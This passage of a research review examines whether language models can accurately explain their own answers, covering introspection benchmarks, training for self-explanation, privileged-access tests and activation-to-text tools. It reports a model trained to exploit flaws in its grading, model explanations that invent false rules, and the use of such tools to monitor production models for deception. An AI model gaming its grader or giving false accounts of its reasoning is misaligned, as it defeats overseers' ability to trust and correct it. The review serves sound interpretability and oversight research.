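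- **Table lookup.** One table gives a number for each Greek letter, and another gives a colour for each number. The model sees two letters and has to name a colour. If the letters stand for 17 and 5, the answer is the colour for 12, but the instructions never mention subtraction.
- **A small board game.** Each player has one piece on a four-by-four board and moves it one square at a time. A piece can capture only when it starts from a "hot" square, and the hot squares alternate like the dark squares on a chessboard.
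- **Chess.** The model gives the first move of the solution to a puzzle.

After each answer, the researchers asked the model to justify it. In separate conversations, they asked it to state the rules of every task except chess. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the replies.

Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but on chess and the board game, the models' explanations didn't improve to match. The explanations often included made-up rules, such as one that allowed a move only if the square between the pieces was hot. The researchers conclude that the models generally couldn't give a correct reason for their answers, with sorting as a partial exception.

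The lookup task is especially useful because the tables changed every time, so the model couldn't memorise the colours and probably had to subtract to find the right one. But in the board game, a model might have learned to choose good moves without representing the rules as a person would.

The apparent success on sorting may be guesswork. Increasing order is the most obvious way to sort numbers, and the sorted list was already in the conversation when the model had to justify its answer. The researchers found a similar problem in a lookup task that used addition instead of subtraction. The trained model often stated the right rule, but it had guessed that rule about as often before training.

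A model sometimes said that it sorted the numbers by length and then alphabetically. This rule gives the right order for any list of positive whole numbers, even though it sounds wrong. For example, it puts 7 before 12 and 12 before 35. The model's answers therefore can't show whether it used this rule, and only evidence from inside the model could.

The researchers also trained both models on the board game with rewards for good moves, and let them reason in writing before moving. The models learned to play but still couldn't state the rules, and their written reasoning was incoherent or illegible. Before training, both had said they didn't know the game. Afterwards, Llama stated false rules, while gpt-oss-20b still said it didn't know them, which was arguably the more accurate self-description.

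These results come from two small models with very narrow training, and the researchers warn against generalizing too broadly from them. The models that learned to sort were notably worse at inserting a new number into a sorted list, so they may not have learned a general rule that they could report. The long chess training also damaged the models' ability to give coherent explanations of anything, so their bad explanations of chess moves may not show a lack of self-knowledge.

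### Explaining a mistake after seeing the answer

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, the study of guessing authors' ages, larger models read three handwritten exam answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and matched them to a 17-year-old boy, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The boy wrote the most formal answer, and the man wrote about hockey tickets.

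In 603 sessions, the researcher then revealed the correct labels and asked the model what had led to its original choices. The models blamed the texts or the setup in only four explanations. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. It opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, and it often mentioned stereotypes.

| Model | Right, no context given | Average confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
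|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 14% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 4% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 60% |

Random matching would get 33% right. DeepSeek mentioned stereotypes most often but was the least accurate and most confident model. The paper concludes that such explanations are better seen as plausible text than as a record of how the model made its judgements.

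The table doesn't establish that. A model that relies heavily on stereotypes should mention them often if it explains itself accurately, so DeepSeek's explanations may well be true. The contrast also depends on DeepSeek alone. Among the other five models, the more accurate ones tended to mention stereotypes more often.

A better reason for doubt is that the models explained their answers after seeing the right labels. Anyone who saw that a model had attributed a formal answer to an older writer could suggest stereotyping as the cause, so DeepSeek could have made that diagnosis without access to how it reached its answer.

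The study identified one cause of errors. When the researcher introduced the texts as coming from a community-college biology final, Claude's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. A neutral label, "a written survey", had no such effect. An accurate explanation of many of Claude's mistakes would therefore mention the college label. The study searched Claude's 96 explanations for phrases blaming the text or setup and found none, but the search wasn't designed to find mentions of the label, which readers could check for in the published transcripts.

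The study used only three texts and counted words instead of having people assess the explanations. It also didn't test how well people do at the same task. It shows that a model can describe a plausible cause of its mistakes and still make them in other sessions, but it doesn't show whether the description was accurate.

### Introspect-Bench

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report a more positive result. They conclude that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items of four kinds:

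- A model predicts a particular word in the answer it would give to a question.
- It predicts which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step.
- It reads one of its own answers and picks the version of the question that produced it.
- It writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word.

Most of these tasks require a model to predict what it would say, which researchers can check by running it. None requires the model to explain how it reached an answer. Naphade and colleagues leave tests of models' knowledge of their own internal mechanisms to future work, and describe this knowledge as very limited even in large models.

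On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). But the other models hadn't been trained on the target model's answers, whereas Binder and colleagues' test for privileged access uses an outside model that has been. Song and colleagues also object that a model may predict itself best simply because no other model resembles it as closely, a point discussed in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gave the outside model the same training data about the target model and found no advantage for self-prediction in two small models.

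Nearly every model scored over 90% on the clue game, so that test hardly distinguishes between them. All but one scored between 36% and 47% on recognising the original question. That is well above chance if they chose from five options, as the paper's description implies, but only slightly above it if they chose from three, as in the prompt the paper prints.

The ethical dilemmas provide the most interesting evidence. The researchers compared a model's choices after written reasoning with its immediate answer and with its prediction of what it would choose. They measured the mismatch between two sets of probabilities, p and q, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

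KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Suppose a model chooses option A with 80% probability after reasoning. If its immediate answer gives A a 50% probability, the divergence is 0.19. If it predicts a 70% chance of choosing A after reasoning, the divergence is 0.03. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer than its immediate answers to what it chose after reasoning.

The prediction therefore contains information that the immediate answer lacks, but this may not be information about the model itself. Asking a model to predict what it would conclude after careful thought could simply lead it to consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues' own analysis of Qwen3-32B fits this explanation. The model's attention was spread more widely over the text when it predicted its choice, and they suggest that this led to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

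### Which questions models answer well

Without special training, models answer questions about themselves best when they can do so by repeating the task. For example, a model can predict the first word of its reply using the same computation that would produce it. Something similar may explain why the larger models that Kalyvas and colleagues tested were better at editing a film review to reverse their own judgment of it.

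Models can also often tell whether they know something. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude declines by default to answer questions about people, but features for familiar names suppress this response. Claude says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but says it doesn't know which sport "Michael Batkin" plays. However, the mechanism may respond to the name rather than to what the model knows about the person. In one case, Claude recognised a researcher's name, wrongly treated this as a sign that it could name one of their papers, and made one up.

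Models do worse when neither the answer nor common knowledge reveals what they would do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Laine and colleagues tested this with situations where two decision rules applied equally well. Every model they tested was only slightly better than chance at predicting which rule it would use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that a model's judgment of whether a sentence is grammatical predicts its own probability for that sentence no better than it predicts other models' probabilities.

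Models are least reliable at explaining how they got an answer when their method differs from the one people would expect. Claude left its size estimate out of its explanation, and models often don't mention hints that changed their answers. Even a model that detects an injected concept may be unable to name it, let alone explain what it did.

A standard human explanation can be right when the model uses the human method. If Claude said it answered "Austin" because Dallas is in Texas, that would be true, since researchers found this step in its internal computation. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 sounded just as natural but was false. A user who sees only the explanations cannot tell which one matches what the model did.

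## Whether training can make self-explanations accurate

Developers could try to train models to explain themselves correctly, but they would need to know which explanations are correct. A developer can reward Claude for adding 36 and 59 just by knowing that the sum is 95, but rewarding it for explaining how it got 95 requires knowing how it did so, which Anthropic's researchers could work out only in part. If people reward explanations that sound right, they will reward Claude for saying that it carried the 1, even though that isn't how it got the answer.

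Researchers have tried three ways to establish what causes a model's choices. They can install the cause themselves, find it with tools that look inside the model, or edit the prompt and rerun the model to see what changes its answer.

### Installing the cause

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Each character made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between two condos, and the options always differed in the same five attributes. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100, and the character chose the option with the higher score:

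score = Σ (weight of attribute × value of attribute)

Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −30, and two condos differ only in these attributes, whose values run from 0 to 1. The first has 0.9 for light and 0.8 for ceiling height, which adds 72 − 24 = 48 to its score. The second has 0.5 and 0.1, which adds 40 − 3 = 37, so Macbeth chooses the first.

The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. The models learned the weights well, as the weights they used in later choices had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models to imagine making a choice and report only their weights, so the models couldn't infer the weights from choices they had just written. Finally, the researchers trained the models to report the intended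 weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half.

| Correlation between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Installed preferences, before training to report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Installed preferences, after training to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Other preferences, before training to report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Other preferences, after training to report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

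The original models, which had not been trained on the choices, reported weights that barely correlated with the installed ones (0.10 and −0.01), so the trained models weren't just guessing from what most people like. The best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

The last two rows cover preferences that nobody had installed, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would choose. This result is more useful because developers don't install most of the causes they want a model to explain. But a model could do well by describing what anyone would expect Valjean to like, since the same common knowledge shapes its choices. The training may also have taught the models to use the scale better, for example by giving a negative weight to something they prefer less of.

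Plunkett and colleagues didn't test whether the models were introspecting. They suggest that training on the choices might also have disposed the models to describe those choices correctly, without inspecting how they choose. Every test involved weighing attributes, so the results don't show whether a model trained this way could explain how it adds two numbers.

### Taking the answers from interpretability tools

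Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, got their right answers from experiments on a model's internals. They left the model itself unchanged and trained either a copy of it or a different model as the explainer. There were three tasks, each with its own explainer:

- The explainer receives a feature from the model's activations in place of a word, and describes what kind of text activates it. If the feature responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris, a good answer is "city names".
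- The explainer sees "Paris is the capital of" and predicts how the model's next word would change if researchers replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of".
- The explainer sees a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and predicts how the model's answer would change without it.

Training helped a great deal on the second task. The share of Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself that were exactly right rose from 5% to 64%, and Llama-3.1-8B's share rose from 3% to 49%. On hints, Qwen improved from 30% to 63%, but Llama fell from 21% to 18%. Llama got better at predicting whether its answer would change, but its predictions of the new answer were no better than guessing.

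The skill of describing features carried over to whole activations, which combine many features. To score a description, Li and colleagues used it to predict how active the feature or activation would be on different words, then correlated the predictions with the real activity. On whole activations, Llama scored about 0.50 after training and 0.43 without it. But the study used a separate explainer for each task, so it doesn't show whether learning to describe features would help a model explain the effect of a hint.

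The tools also make mistakes, which an explainer may learn to copy. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions with the lowest possible grade and blamed the explainer for only 27. Most of the others involved faulty labels, inconsistent grading or features that rarely activate.

### Rerunning the model with an edited prompt

The third source of right answers needs no access to a model's internals. *Would this change your answer?* presents CHIVE, an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies to real users' prompts. When it finds some, an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, edits the prompt in several ways and reruns the model to see which edits make the behaviour more or less common.

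In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = (random whole number from 0 to max − 1) + min

In 26 of 30 replies, Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, which shows that the original names had caused it.

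Each experiment provides a question with a known answer, such as "If the parameters had different names, would your description change?" The answer is "yes" if the edit changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by at most 15 points. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions about itself, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model acted as its own investigator, so its improvement couldn't come from copying a more capable model.

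They then tested the models on hints, which the training hadn't targeted. Some hints were a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal story, and others suggested an answer to an exam question. Each model saw its own reply and had to say whether it would have answered differently without the hint. The accuracies below are calculated from the published error rates.

| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same text |
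|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam hint | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam hint | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered that the hint had mattered, and the large one almost always answered that it hadn't. Training didn't fully correct this in the large model, which still identified only 11% of the cases in which a user's opinion had changed its verdict.

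Both models also improved on new CHIVE questions, including some from simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The training transferred much more broadly than in earlier studies. But the trained models answered these questions only about as well as Opus, which had no training on their behaviour and simply read the conversation.

The bigger weakness is that a yes-or-no question already names the suspected cause, which anyone who can run the model could test directly. A user who asks "why did you do that?" wants to learn of a cause they hadn't thought of. Training the models to write such explanations made the large model better at saying when a hint had influenced it (from 59% to 68%), but didn't improve the small one. On other behaviours, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations often contained specific,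 confident claims that were wrong.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

A model that learns to predict its own behaviour may have *privileged access* to information that an outsider lacks. Or it may have learned patterns that any model could learn. The usual test has five steps:

1. Record how model A behaves on many problems.
2. Train A to predict its own behaviour from this record.
3. Train model B on the same record, in the same way.
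4. Ask both models to predict A's behaviour on new problems.
5. Repeat the test with a record of B's behaviour.

The last step is necessary because A may be better at making predictions in general. Suppose A is right about itself 80% of the time and B is right about A 70% of the time. If A also predicts B better than B predicts itself, the first result is no evidence of privileged access. If each model predicts itself better than the other model can, a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

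Three teams have run versions of this test. In the table, "itself" means a model's accuracy about its own behaviour, and "outsider" means the other model's accuracy about the same behaviour.

| Study | What the models predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Features of their own answers | Advantage on some tasks |
| Binder and colleagues | Effect of a hint | No advantage |
| Li and colleagues | Effect of replacing activations | Qwen: itself 64%, outsider 54%. Llama: itself 49%, outsider 42% |
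| Li and colleagues | Effect of a hint | Qwen: itself 63%, outsider 15%. Llama: itself 18%, outsider 33% |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Effect of edits to varied prompts | No advantage for Qwen or Llama |

Li and colleagues count their hint results as evidence of privileged access because each model predicts itself better than it predicts the other (63% against 33% for Qwen, and 18% against 15% for Llama). The usual test instead compares how well two models predict the same model. On that test, only Qwen has an advantage in predicting itself, and it may just be the better predictor, since it also predicts Llama better than Llama does.

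The pattern is still some evidence. If Llama's behaviour were simply harder to predict than the other model's, Llama should have found it harder to predict too. But Llama predicted both models' new answers so poorly that the small difference between its two scores is weak evidence.

So the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. *Would this change your answer?* used the same two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and offers two other possible explanations. Privileged access may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none for hints with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Or it may take more data to appear on varied tasks, because a model has to learn how it generally behaves before it can benefit from anything only it can detect.

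Reply length may also matter. In Li and colleagues' hint task, the behaviour to predict is a single letter, which a model can work out in one forward pass and then report. In CHIVE, the behaviour appears somewhere in a reply of up to 500 tokens, and the model has to answer "yes" or "no" immediately, so it can't write the reply first and check.

Li and colleagues' results on replaced activations are stronger, because each model predicted itself better than the outside model did. But most of this advantage didn't come from reading the activations. When the researchers left the activation out of the question, Qwen was still right about itself 60% of the time, compared with 54% for the Llama model that was given the activation. Qwen may have done better partly because it could already predict how it would complete a sentence like "Rome is the capital of".

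A model's advantage in describing its own features may come from its familiarity with their format. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.45 at describing its own features, while Llama-3.1-70B, which is nearly nine times larger, scored 0.40 on the same features. After Li and colleagues trained a layer to convert the small model's activations into the large model's format, the large model also scored 0.45. On whole activations, it still scored only 0.34 against the small model's 0.50, so the conversion didn't remove the advantage entirely.

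### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

Training a model to explain itself also changes how it behaves, so a record of its old behaviour gradually goes out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether the model's explanations go out of date too. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answers would change if part of the prompt were removed, using a record of its behaviour from before training. They also penalised it for departing from its original answers, but its behaviour still drifted somewhat.

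When the old record and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases on exam questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements of Reddit posts, and 63% on whether to refuse a request. Guo and colleagues call this *introspective coupling*. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations matched the old record better.

Qwen also learned to explain its own behaviour when the training explanations described a different model. Guo and colleagues trained it on explanations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's behaviour, only 53% of which were also correct for Qwen. Qwen's explanations still described its own behaviour more accurately than they described Llama's. They were correct about Qwen 69% of the time, compared with 88% when it was trained on explanations of its own behaviour.

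Guo and colleagues propose that coupling requires the training explanations to agree well enough with the model's current behaviour throughout training. To test this, they generated new explanations at every step and made a set percentage of them wrong at random. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the explanations were right, but not when only 60% were.

In their abstract for the machine learning conference ICML, Guo and colleagues write that coupling occurs "only when" the explanations remain similar enough to the model's behaviour. They are more cautious in the full paper, because an experiment with different learning rates produced evidence against this condition. The Llama experiment is also hard to reconcile with a 70% threshold, since Llama's explanations were right for Qwen only about half the time. Perhaps random errors do more damage than the errors in a similar model's explanations.

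Coupling probably occurs because the model uses some of the same computation to answer a question and to explain its answer. When Guo and colleagues copied activations from one exam question to another, the effects on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the explanations depend on what they describe, as a report must.

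But they describe what the model would answer, with little about how it would reach that answer. A model could predict what it would answer without a hint by ignoring the hint and solving the problem. This would also explain why coupling was weakest for refusals, the only one of the three behaviours that depended on a freely written reply.

The skill carried over to new behaviour of the same kind. Guo and colleagues taught the model answers to nonsense questions full of invented words, without training it to explain them. It then predicted with 90.5% accuracy how a hint affected those answers. A version that hadn't learned these answers did no better than chance. But each model trained on explanations for only one type of task, so the study doesn't show that a model can learn to explain itself in general.

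### Translating activations into text

Two other tools get information from a model without asking it to explain itself. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, such as what language the text was in. A *natural language autoencoder* is not given a question. Šekrst and Geld criticise this tool for identifying activations without explaining them.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic trains the tool's two networks, a verbalizer that puts an activation into words and a reconstructor that rebuilds it from those words alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, and first practise on summaries written by Claude. They then train together to increase this score:

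share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of rebuilt activations / average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's scored between 0.6 and 0.8. This scoring method doesn't need a known answer to "why did you do that?", because it compares the reconstruction with the original activation. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the words are true or even readable, since the two networks could develop a private code.

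The researchers found little sign of such a code. When they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the score fell only slightly. They also tested whether the descriptions revealed facts that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Results on these tests improved with training, though one rose only from 83% to 86%.

A stricter check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The descriptions suggested it was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, used the reconstructor to turn this edit into a change in activations, and applied the change to Claude. The method worked about half the time, and when it did, the new line usually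 ended in "mouse" or "house".

The tool can also suggest why a model gave a right answer. In one test, Claude had to use a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The tool's descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out the answer while reading the question and had relied on that instead of the calculator's result. The researchers found the same thing when they traced Claude's features with another method.

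### What the translations get wrong

The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the score for rebuilding activations improved.

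Activation oracles produce made-up answers too, and these can be harder to recognise because the question suggests a plausible answer. If someone asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle might output "yes" without any basis in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that rewording a question could raise or lower their oracles' test scores by about ten percentage points.

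*Would this change your answer?* tested whether either tool helps explain ordinary behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted which edits would change Gemma's replies. Its discrimination score was 0.814 with only the conversation, 0.810 with an activation oracle as well, and 0.808 with a natural language autoencoder. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the autoencoder.

In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled the model making the prediction. Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", copying it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predicting model wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't change Gemma's choice.

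The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed Gemma's behaviour.

Autoencoders have been more useful for finding hidden motives. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave one to an AI agent investigating a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how it was graded. The agent could identify this motive without seeing the training data, which earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed. This task may be easier because a hidden motive appears in the activations as something that doesn't belong in the conversation, much like an injected concept, whereas the cause of an ordinary answer is usually in the prompt.

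### An instrument or a self-report

A natural language autoencoder is a tool for reading a model's activations. Its verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, starts as a copy of the model but becomes a separate network through further training, and it receives one activation instead of the whole conversation. Because the model under study doesn't write the descriptions, a correct one isn't evidence that the model understands itself, just as a correct brain scan isn't evidence that the patient understands their own brain. The same is true of activation oracles.

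Li and colleagues train a copy of a model to describe the original, which they acknowledge isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense. In Plunkett's and Guo's experiments, the same model makes the choices and describes them.

Using a verbalizer to find out what happened inside a model has some advantages over asking the model itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model answering a follow-up question can reread the conversation and draw conclusions it hadn't reached when it replied. It might also answer dishonestly. A verbalizer that receives only one activation has less opportunity to draw new conclusions, and its training rewards it for describing that activation fully, including anything the original model wouldn't disclose.

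Anthropic already monitors its models in production with tools that translate activations into text. In the December *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that this monitoring has become more urgent because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. But Anthropic's interpretability team judges in the same update that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor that gets details wrong can still be useful, as long as a recurring theme such as deception prompts someone to investigate. An explanation needs to be more accurate than that if a user will accept it without checking.
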